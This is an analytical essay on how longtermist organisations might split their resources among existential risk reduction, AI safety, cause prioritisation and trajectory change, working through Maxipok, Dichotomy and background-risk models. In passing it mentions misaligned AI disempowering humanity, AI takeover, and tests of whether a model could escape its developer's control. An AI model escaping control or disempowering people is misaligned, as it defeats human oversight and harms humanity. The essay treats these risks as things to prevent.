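# How longtermist organisations should divide their effort between existential risk, AI safety, cause prioritisation and long-run trajectories

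## The four objectives and how they overlap

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The charities, foundations and research institutes that start from this view still have to decide what to work on. Suppose one of them can hire one more researcher or spend another million dollars. It could try to lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroys most of its potential. It could work on AI safety in particular. It could try to improve the futures in which no such catastrophe happens, which is known as trajectory change. Or it could fund research into which problems most deserve the money, known as cause prioritisation.

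The philosopher William MacAskill gave that definition of longtermism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, defends a stronger version, in which impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. It compares humanity to a teenager choosing what to study, whose enjoyment over the next few years matters much less than the rest of their life. The two versions can lead to different budgets, because an organisation that holds only the weaker one may also give weight to people alive now. MacAskill grants in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that obligations to those people generally favour preventing catastrophe. A pandemic would kill them, whereas a badly drafted space treaty would mostly harm their distant descendants.

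The choice differs somewhat between kinds of organisation. A funder can move money from one aim to another within a year or so, if there is work worth funding. A research institute hires specialists, and a philosopher who has spent five years on population ethics can't easily switch to testing AI models. Career advisers such as 80,000 Hours influence other people's careers, so their mistakes may take a decade to show. Field-builders, who run fellowships and training courses, face a similar delay because what they teach this year affects which researchers other organisations can hire later.

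### What each aim covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of existential risk covers two outcomes. Intelligent life that began on Earth could die out too early, or it could survive but lose most of its potential for good. People often overlook the second. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned AI that disempowers humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as people have conserved giant pandas. This would be an existential catastrophe even though humans had not gone extinct. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) adds the examples of a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

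Greaves also explains why "human extinction" would be a poor definition even of the first half. Humans will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the concern is early extinction. And if another intelligent and sentient species replaced humans, that need not be a catastrophe (a distinction that matters a good deal for AI).

In 2025 Founders Pledge, a charity that guides entrepreneurs' giving, made it a priority to strengthen diplomatic channels between the great powers, chiefly the United States, Russia and China (*Reducing global catastrophic risks*). Most wars that such channels might prevent would fall well short of existential catastrophe, so the project lowers existential risk only by making the worst wars less likely.

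Longtermists mostly use the term "AI safety" to mean technical and governance work to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophe, above all by acting against human intentions. A typical project would test whether a model could escape its developer's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for loss-of-control risk assessment, alongside system evaluations and the study of downstream impacts. Governments and companies often use the term more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote with over a hundred other experts, deals with general-purpose AI as a whole. The risks it covers range from cyber misuse to reliability failures, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A chatbot that gives unreliable answers is an AI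 safety problem in this broad sense but has little to do with existential risk.

Cause prioritisation research tries to find the most pressing problems and compare interventions across them, according to *Cause prioritization*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, turned several years of such work into a fund. Its model requires assumptions about how to weigh the welfare of different species, how much to discount the future, how much risk to accept, how to combine rival ethical views and how AI might affect everything else. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* then used the model's recommended split to distribute more than $700,000 across global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. A longtermist organisation needs a narrower range, but it could use the same sort of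 model to compare a grant for AI safety with a grant for better space law.

### Three meanings of "trajectory change"

Trajectory change is the hardest of the four to pin down, partly because authors use the words for different things.

The broadest use of "trajectory change" comes from Beckstead's doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead describes the world's trajectory as a collection of graphs, each plotting something that matters over time, such as wealth, happiness or the state of science. Any action that alters the curves, rather than just moving the world along them faster, is a trajectory change. On this use, it makes no sense to ask whether to work on existential risk or on trajectory change, because preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example of trajectory change.

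MacAskill divides the objectives differently in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. The comment starts from Ord's model, in which the value of humanity's future equals its average value over time multiplied by its duration. MacAskill calls extending the duration "ensuring civilisational survival" and raising the average a positive trajectory change. He separates them because duration is plausibly all or nothing, while the average could fall anywhere from the best possible to the worst. Civilisation probably either ends within a thousand years or lasts for billions. A permanent world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but in this framework preventing one is a trajectory change, because the dictatorship would drastically lower the average without shortening the duration.

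The narrowest use of "trajectory change" excludes all existential catastrophes. The Forethought Foundation's definition, which *Thoughts on trajectory changes* repeats, covers very long-lasting improvements to the value achieved at each point in time, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

| A lasting success | Wide sense | Average-value sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a pandemic that would cause human extinction | Yes | No | No |
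| Preventing a permanent dictatorship that would destroy most of the future's value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Giving a permanent world institution a somewhat better constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

From here on, "trajectory change" means a lasting change in how good the future is that does not come from changing the chance of existential catastrophe. This narrow sense keeps a project from being counted twice. *Past and future trajectory changes* sets three conditions that help to sort real cases. The change must be extremely long-lasting, morally significant, and not something that would have happened a little later anyway. In Beckstead's examples, the light bulb fails the last condition because someone else would soon have invented it if Edison had not, whereas the US Constitution came out of one particular group's deliberations and could easily have been different.

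A present-day project of this kind would be to write reauthorisation clauses into treaties on space resources or the rights of digital beings, so that the rules lapse unless governments renew them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest this in *Beyond Existential Risk*, along with a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. Both aim to stop an early and perhaps careless decision from binding everyone who comes later.

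The narrow sense has an unclear border. It covers the loss of "most" of the potential or, in one of the definitions Greaves considers, "a large fraction" of the future's value, and neither phrase specifies an amount. A regime that permanently destroyed 90% of the future's value would clearly be an existential catastrophe, and one that destroyed 5% clearly would not. But an organisation that works against concentrations of power is trying to prevent both, and it can't know in advance which one its work would prevent.

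### Why the four are not parallel

A budget divided equally among the four objectives would be misleading, because AI safety in the longtermist sense is mostly a part of existential risk reduction. An organisation that gives a quarter of its money to each gives about half to existential risk.

Trajectory change is another route to a better long-term future, so it competes with existential risk reduction for money and staff. The two can also help each other. Beckstead mentions teaching the next generation slightly better moral values, which might lower existential risk and would also improve the future if no catastrophe came. AI work can serve both goals too. Forethought's list of promising ways to improve futures in which humanity survives includes making advanced AI "not merely corrigible" (willing to accept correction) but also equipped with good, reflective values. Making AI corrigible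 is AI safety work and giving it good values is trajectory change, but one team could do both.

Cause prioritisation research studies how to divide effort among causes, so it makes a catastrophe less likely only if somebody acts on the findings. A million-dollar study does nothing for the future if every funder who reads it goes on making the same grants. But if it leads them to move a hundred million dollars to a much better use, it may do more good per dollar than spending on any of the other three objectives.

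### Expected value

Longtermists mostly compare such different projects by their expected value, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem therefore counts the same as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses this rule and describes it as a good approximation for people who dislike risk. The rule matters a lot here because many longtermist projects will probably achieve nothing and owe nearly all their expected value to a small chance of a very large effect.

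With expected value in hand, the border between existential risk and trajectory change can be exact. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if the world avoids it, and count the value after a catastrophe as roughly zero. Write P₀ and K₀ for the figures if the organisation wastes its money, and P₁ and K₁ for the figures if it goes ahead with a project. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the gain in expected value like this:

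gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the project's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and that a future without catastrophe would be worth 50 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. A treaty on AI raises the chance to 81% and the value to 51. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, and its trajectory impact is 0.81 × 1, or 0.81. One treaty can therefore serve both aims, and the sum shows how much each contributes to its value. Under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, an organisation would maximise only P, the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

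### The value of the next dollar

An organisation with one more million dollars doesn't need to know how much good a whole field does. It needs the marginal value, meaning the good that the next unit of money or work would do, given what everyone already spends. The usual way to estimate it is to break it into scale, neglectedness and tractability. The funder Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with researchers in Oxford. (80,000 Hours says "solvability" for tractability.)

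- Scale: if people solved the problem, how much better would the world be?
- Tractability: if they doubled the resources going into it, what share of the problem would they solve?
- Neglectedness: how little money or work does the problem receive already? The less it receives, the larger the proportional increase that an extra dollar brings.

In the precise version, multiplying the three quantities cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra dollar or per extra person. For long-run effects, 80,000 Hours measures scale by how much a full solution would reduce extinction risk or raise the expected value of the future. Survival and trajectory change can therefore be compared using a common measure.

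The framework tends to score narrow problems above broad ones, a known weakness that matters particularly for these four aims. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Similarly, "AI safety" could beat "existential risk" only because the score for existential risk averages in its least promising parts. A fair comparison would be between one specific project and another.

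Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as spending grows. The common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending produces the same gain. The benefit is then k × log(R) plus a constant, where R is total spending and k depends on the field. The marginal value is k divided by R, so if spending in a field were ten times higher, the next dollar would produce a tenth of the value.

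Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on one problem and $10 million on another, and that each doubling of either sum buys 10 units of good. An extra million raises spending on the first problem by 1% and buys about 0.14 units, while the same million raises spending on the second by 10% and buys about 1.4 units. If the first problem were ten times as important, a doubling there would buy 100 units. The extra million would then buy about 1.4 units on either problem, and an organisation would have little reason to prefer one over the other. If other funders then raised spending on the second problem to $100 million, the next million there would buy only about 0.14 units, a tenth of what it would buy on the first.

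Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argues that returns should be roughly logarithmic wherever a field contains many different problems. One piece of evidence is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States rose linearly over time while research spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce, though Cotton-Barratt admits that other causes may have contributed. The theory also breaks down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near its end, where they may be lower.

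80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* likewise treats logarithmic returns as the most plausible, though not certain, and allows that returns may even increase while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue. It adds that for a one-off research problem, the relevant figure is all the money ever spent on it, not just this year's. *Against neglectedness* is one of several critiques arguing that the whole approach relies too heavily on neglectedness. The doubts are most serious for trajectory change and cause prioritisation research, which have both had little attention so far. A tenth researcher in either field might add more than the formula predicts, or might find no good project ready to work on.

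When the extra resource is a person, fit also matters. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. If that's roughly right, an excellent candidate for the more crowded problem in the example could be a better hire than an average candidate for the neglected one.

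## Why existential risk reduction became the default, and the case against it

Longtermists came to focus on existential risk in stages. In the late twentieth century, fear of a nuclear winter led scientists and philosophers to think about human extinction in general. Bostrom then broadened the subject to include any catastrophe that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, and his argument persuaded many people to make reducing these risks their top priority.

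### The argument from astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, opens with an apparent case for settling space quickly. Stars are giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, so potential lives are lost every year that nobody settles space. Bostrom estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

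Bostrom argues that for standard utilitarians (who hold that people should maximise total wellbeing), reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", even though such numbers might lead them to put faster technological progress first. A delay would lose only a tiny part of the future, because galaxies last for billions of years and anything people do now will change when space is settled by only years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, a one-percentage-point chance of losing all of it is as bad as a certain delay of ten million years.

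The argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up the value of different lives and doesn't count later lives for less, and Bostrom thinks it survives some relaxation of both conditions. But it depends on counting it as a loss if possible future people never exist. If someone cares only about how well life goes for actual people, and nobody alive today will live to see space settled, then the harm is that extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives of 2003. Bostrom puts that in the same range as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, the stakes become enormous again, but speed then matters as well as safety, because those people could die of old age first.

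Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok in *Existential Risks* (2002) and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom described it as at best a rule of thumb. By 2013 many people in the effective altruism movement had drawn a stronger conclusion, that the best charities must be those working directly on particular existential risks. Maxipok doesn't imply this because, as Bostrom pointed out, it leaves open whether direct work, such as asteroid defence, lowers the total risk more than indirect work does.

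### Beckstead's adjustment and Bostrom's reply

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* ranks existential risk reduction above faster development because faster development gains only a few years out of billions. In 2013, Beckstead found a gap in this argument. A change in values or institutions that lasted as long as civilisation would affect all of those billions of years, and Bostrom's comparison gives no reason to rank such a change below existential risk reduction.

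Beckstead argued that the size of a problem doesn't determine where the next dollar should go. Preventing extinction would obviously be better than improving social norms so that the whole future goes one millionth better, but the smaller improvement might be much easier to achieve or might have nobody working on it. Beckstead therefore proposed the broader aim of making the path-dependent parts of the far future, those that depend on what happens now, go as well as possible. That aim gives more weight to broad work such as improving education and political institutions, because few people can tell in advance which small changes will last. No one could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, for instance. Beckstead claimed only that Bostrom's argument leaves open whether such work is better than existential risk reduction.

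Bostrom replied that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct, but that a principle weakened all the way to "maximise expected good" is useless. Many bad trajectories already count as existential catastrophes, since a civilisation permanently stuck in a radically worse state has lost most of its potential. In the part of his reply quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he said the concept is useful to the extent that likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He thought they might, because extinction is close to all or nothing and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible track over time. But he also granted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome with them, in which case a more complicated calculation would be needed.

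### When a safer future is a worse one

MacAskill and Assadi give such a calculation in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They split the value of the AI treaty into an existential impact, (P₁ − P₀) × K₀, and a trajectory impact, P₁ × (K₁ − K₀), where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future if the world avoids it.

Someone who follows Maxipok looks only at the existential impact. That does no harm if the trajectory impact is tiny or has the same sign, but MacAskill and Assadi describe a case in which it is large and negative.

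In their Strong World Government case, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If K₀ is 1, K₁ is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The world government therefore causes a net loss of 0.04, yet under Maxipok, governments should form it.

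The two options would be equally good if the world government made the future 1% less valuable, since a certain 0.99 equals a 99% chance of 1. In general, the permanent loss that cancels a reduction in risk is (P₁ − P₀) ÷ P₁, where P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe before and after the action. If an action reduced a 50% risk to 49%, the break-even loss would be about 2%. Unless the remaining risk is very high, an organisation can treat each percentage point of existential risk as worth roughly a 1% change in the value of all the futures without a catastrophe. A project that reduces risk does more harm than good if it lowers the value of those futures by more than the break-even loss.

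The example depends on its numbers, which count the extinction risk for a single century. If the terrorists' weapons stayed available and the 1% risk came back every century for ten centuries, civilisation would have only about a 90% chance of surviving without the world government. The government would then be the better choice despite the 5% loss. If its rule destroyed 95% of the future's value, however, forming it would itself be an existential catastrophe, and Maxipok would rightly rule it out. Maxipok goes wrong when losses are permanent, too small to count as catastrophes and still larger than the reduction in risk. A defender of Maxipok needs a reason to think that such losses are rare.

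### Dichotomy

The usual reason is the one in Bostrom's reply, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures cluster at either near-zero or very high value, with little in between, and that no action can move them out of those clusters. The second part matters because futures might form two clusters today and still be open to influence.

They also restate Maxipok as the testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible gain would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

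Dichotomy leads to this version of Maxipok if people can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and if differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the distance between the two. MacAskill and Assadi accept both assumptions. Suppose that every future without a catastrophe is worth between 99 and 100 points and every future with one is worth about zero. Improving the good futures would then gain at most one point, while removing a 20% risk of catastrophe would gain about 20.

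There are serious arguments for Dichotomy, though it looks false at first sight. A dictator with permanent control of the world could use that control to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible or anything in between.

### Convergence on a near-best society

Bostrom's remark about civilisations approaching the best track suggests one argument that futures which start out middling would improve. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90% of it, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough.

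MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator who holds all power. No rival or evolutionary pressure could force this dictator towards one kind of society, so the outcome would depend on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If learning it would change the dictator's aims, the dictator could refuse to listen to moral arguments in order to preserve those aims. Societies without a dictator could also misjudge what is good, ignore it or find that earlier decisions prevented them from acting on it.

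A better argument for convergence is that as people grow richer, they get less and less out of spending more on themselves, while the satisfaction they get from doing good may keep rising in proportion to what they spend on it. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. If someone's satisfaction is 10 × ln(x) + 0.01 × y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods, then with a budget of 1,000 they spend everything on themselves. With a budget of a million, they still spend only 1,000 on themselves, and the other 99.9% goes to moral goods. If future people are immensely rich, they might therefore spend almost everything on moral goods, even if they care about morality very little.

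But the same reasoning applies to any preference that doesn't fade with wealth. Some people might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect galaxies for their own sake. A wish to be the richest person alive fades once that person has overtaken everyone else, but if many people share it, their competition has no natural end. Moral preferences can also be mistaken, and religious believers might spend their galaxies on temples to their god. A defender could answer that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote some fixed cause, would come to agree as they shared their evidence. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that these people would control most of the resources, or that the view they agreed on would be correct.

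### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy might also hold because very good futures are easy to reach. If value has a fairly low upper limit, most surviving civilisations will get close to it.

Many people have intuitions of this sort. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, war and environmental destruction have ended, and animals hardly suffer. Intuitively, no future seems so much better that anyone should give up this one for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling on value also helps with an old problem in decision theory that philosophers call fanaticism. If value has no limit, a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any certain benefit.

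In the simplest version of the view, the value of the world is f(W), where W is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and f keeps rising with W but levels off towards a maximum. This supports Dichotomy only if the maximum falls within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the present world isn't near it already, or survival would add little value.

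The view also makes the value of an action depend on people it can't affect. How much good a new hospital does would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their wellbeing helps determine where on the curve the world now is. The same feature undermines the case for Dichotomy. If the universe contains a great many other civilisations, everything humanity could ever do moves the total only slightly, and a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight. Doubling the good that humanity does would then nearly double the value of that good, much as if there were no ceiling.

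The possibility of extreme suffering further weakens the argument for Maxipok. If vast numbers of beings lived long lives of excruciating pain, it seems natural to think that ten times as many victims would make the future about ten times as bad. Badness therefore apparently has no limit, even if goodness does. Bad futures could then differ immensely in how bad they are, and making one of them less bad could be worth a great deal. MacAskill and Assadi add that humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If a common-sense utopia in one system is already close to the limit of goodness, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation, so this view of value does not support Maxipok.

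In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse look for a version of the view that avoids these problems. Applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes avoids the problems with the ancient Egyptians and the aliens. But if goods and bads have separate curves, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends could make a future less than half as good as the best. A near-best future becomes easy to reach only if one subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider that version implausible for other reasons. It remains possible, but it is a small part of the range of views someone might hold, so it is a weak foundation for a rule meant to guide everyone with an impartial concern for the future.

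### Extremity of the best

Another argument depends on neither convergence nor a ceiling. It starts from the claim that some uses of resources are far better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. A future civilisation either fills the universe with valorium or makes something else. If everything else is worth less than a thousandth as much, a civilisation that makes something else achieves almost nothing by comparison.

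The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless does not support this claim, because the relevant comparison is with the things that future people are likely to make. Hardly any possible arrangements of matter are cars, either, but General Motors still makes cars.

The evidence on how good experiences can get is thin, and most of it concerns humans. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought an ecstasy so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some research has found a similar pattern for pleasant feelings. If pleasure works like that, extra resources bring quickly diminishing returns. Both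 patterns could hold at once, because pleasure might level off within each kind of experience while some kinds are vastly better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet either may be far better than eating ice cream.

However, most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with a neutral existence otherwise. This suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But they may be unable to imagine how good that experience would be. Human pain may also have evolved to be more extreme than human joy, because an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes and no pleasure can improve them as quickly. Other kinds of minds might feel joy as intense as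 the worst human pain.

*Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether a few uses of resources are far better than the rest. *No Easy Eutopia*, published five months earlier, concluded that they probably are. The surveys and thought experiments can't settle the matter because they deal with human brains, whereas the claim is about anything a civilisation could build over billions of years.

### Divided resources

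Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the future may contain some of it and a lot of other things. Groups with different values could each settle a part of space, and a single person could spend some of their wealth on valorium and the rest on themselves. The value of the future would then depend mainly on the share of resources that went to valorium, which could be anywhere from none to all.

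Suppose that people who want to produce valorium control 30% of all resources, and that everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit. The future is then worth about 30% of the best possible one, a value between Dichotomy's two clusters. Raising the first group's share to 31% would raise the future's value to about 31%. If total existential risk is low, that gain would be about three times as large as the gain from reducing the risk by one percentage point. An organisation could produce such a gain by making good moral views slightly more common before space settlement begins, without making any existential catastrophe less likely.

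One objection is that outcomes could cluster again if there were a very large number of groups. If ten thousand groups each had an independent 30% chance of choosing valorium, the total share would almost always fall between 28% and 32%, and influencing any one group would barely change it. Preventing extinction before the division might then seem to be the only thing worth doing. But the groups would all descend from one civilisation and inherit much from it, so their choices would hardly be independent. Changing their common culture before they separated could raise the chance from 30% to 35% for all of them at once, so the objection succeeds only if nobody can influence what the groups have in common.

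This objection to Dichotomy also applies to the idea of convergence, because some groups may never converge. The objection is less decisive if value has a low ceiling, since a few well-run star systems might then be enough to get near the maximum, provided the other groups don't produce much suffering. This seems the most useful argument against Dichotomy for an organisation choosing projects, because it relies on the ordinary political fact that power is usually shared unequally among people who disagree.

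### Uncertainty

Nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true, and this uncertainty might seem enough to defeat it. If someone is unsure whether futures form two clusters or spread out evenly, averaging the two possibilities no longer gives two clean clusters.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this is too quick. If the best futures would be much better in a world where Dichotomy holds, then that possibility should count for more in the average, and an organisation might have to act as if Dichotomy were true even while doubting it. Finding out requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories that disagree about what value is. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this but haven't agreed on one, or even on whether such comparisons make sense.

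One method treats the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes as equal across all theories. Others equalise the difference between the best outcome and zero, or between the worst outcome and zero. Another equalises the variance of value across outcomes. The last treats a small, familiar difference, such as whether someone stubbed a toe today, as equally important in every theory.

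On all of these methods, the best futures are no better if value has a low ceiling than if it has none, so uncertainty doesn't help that argument. The argument from convergence is not much stronger, because future people could ignore moral facts even if such facts exist. This objection also applies to a defender who says that convergence is likely only if moral realism is true (the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks), and that less is at stake if it is false.

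The extreme value of the best futures is more troublesome. If the theories share the same variance or agree about the stubbed toe, the best futures really are better on the theory that valorium is vastly superior. An organisation could then have to act on that theory even if it considered it unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi resist this conclusion because the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme theories. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the best use of resources is ten times as good as an ordinary one, 9% confident that it is a thousand times as good and 0.9% confident that it is a hundred thousand times as good. Those possibilities add 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value of the best use. A 0.09% chance that it is ten billion times as good adds another nine million. Each more extreme theory adds more than all the milder ones combined, so the expected value may not be finite.

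This is a good reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show that the method is wrong. *No Easy Eutopia* relied on a similar step when it argued that someone merely unsure whether the best uses are extremely good should expect that they are. So uncertainty alone doesn't refute the argument from valorium. The stronger answer is that dividing resources produces middling futures however good valorium may be.

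### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The most substantial published defence of Maxipok accepts much of this but denies that it matters as much as MacAskill and Assadi think. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, Cotton-Barratt objects to the phrase "if Maxipok is false" because a rule of thumb can't be true or false. It will sometimes give bad advice, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with the other rules the same people might have followed. Strong World Government shows that Maxipok can fail, which Bostrom never denied.

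Cotton-Barratt also objects that *Beyond Existential Risk* replaces Maxipok with a much stronger claim, which needs an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy to support it. Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form attractive, which is about lock-ins. These are states that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. On the weaker form, most lock-ins that predictably move the future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore be existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would already mean preventing them. Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions, including a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

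A simple model in *No Easy Eutopia* shows how both sides could be partly right. It treats the value of the future as the product of five factors, such as the treatment of digital minds and the diversity of lives, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. A permanent decision that set one factor near zero would be an existential catastrophe, as Cotton-Barratt expects. But a decision that raised one factor from 0.8 to 0.9 would make the future an eighth better, and someone following Maxipok would ignore it. The model doesn't show which kind of decision is more common in the real world, and neither side has tried to count them.

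Maxipok also has a practical advantage. The governments of the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. An organisation that works on survival can look for allies among people with very different ideas of a good future, whereas one that promotes a particular future is more likely to provoke opposition.

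Maxipok is harder to apply than it seems, though. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of their paper, replied that the rule assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. Some think slowing AI development would lower the risk, while others would continue in the hope of solving the problem before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. Maxipok doesn't help them decide who is right. But this is a poor reason to turn to trajectory change, where people have to predict both what an action will do and whether the result will be good.

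In their summary, MacAskill and Assadi propose a broader target, "grand challenges", which are events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. When total risk is low, that is roughly the change from reducing existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. Possible AI takeover and engineered pandemics easily qualify, and the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space could too. They stress that reducing existential risk is still worth just as much in absolute terms.

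Cotton-Barratt replies that MacAskill and Assadi haven't shown that people who pursue these other challenges would do more good in expectation than people who follow Maxipok. This criticism is fair, because the 0.1% threshold brings more problems into consideration but doesn't rank them, and a large problem may offer nothing useful to fund. For now, an organisation could reasonably use Maxipok to find projects, then estimate both terms of the formula for any project that would concentrate power or be hard to reverse. A biosecurity group would rarely need the second estimate when funding better protective equipment, but it would need it if asked to support a permanent global agency with powers to search any laboratory.

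## What survival is worth

The value of a project that makes survival more likely depends on K₀, the value of the future if the world avoids catastrophe. Bostrom took K₀ to be enormous because civilisation could last for billions of years. But a civilisation that survives this century could still destroy itself in a later one. Longtermists use "background risk" to mean the risk that remains in later centuries whatever anyone does about this century's risk. The higher the background risk, the smaller K₀ is. On some ethical views, K₀ is zero or negative however long civilisation lasts.

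### If the risk never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad works out what high background risk implies in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a model of Ord's. Suppose that each century of human existence is worth v, that each carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

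v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1% a century, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose an organisation cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's v and then has the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Those add up to v ÷ r, so

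gain = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f does not depend on the level of risk, r. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but it shortens the future that prevention would save by the same proportion. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls to 18%, and the gain is 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same 10% cut gains 0.002 × 50v, which is also 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

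This is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high (Ord puts it at one in six this century) and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad tests several assumptions that might help them. If the value of each century grows linearly, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v and about 50,000v respectively. Cutting the risk by 10% in this and every future century gains only 0.56v if the risk starts at 20%. In each case, people who think the risk is low have much more reason to reduce it than people who think it is high.

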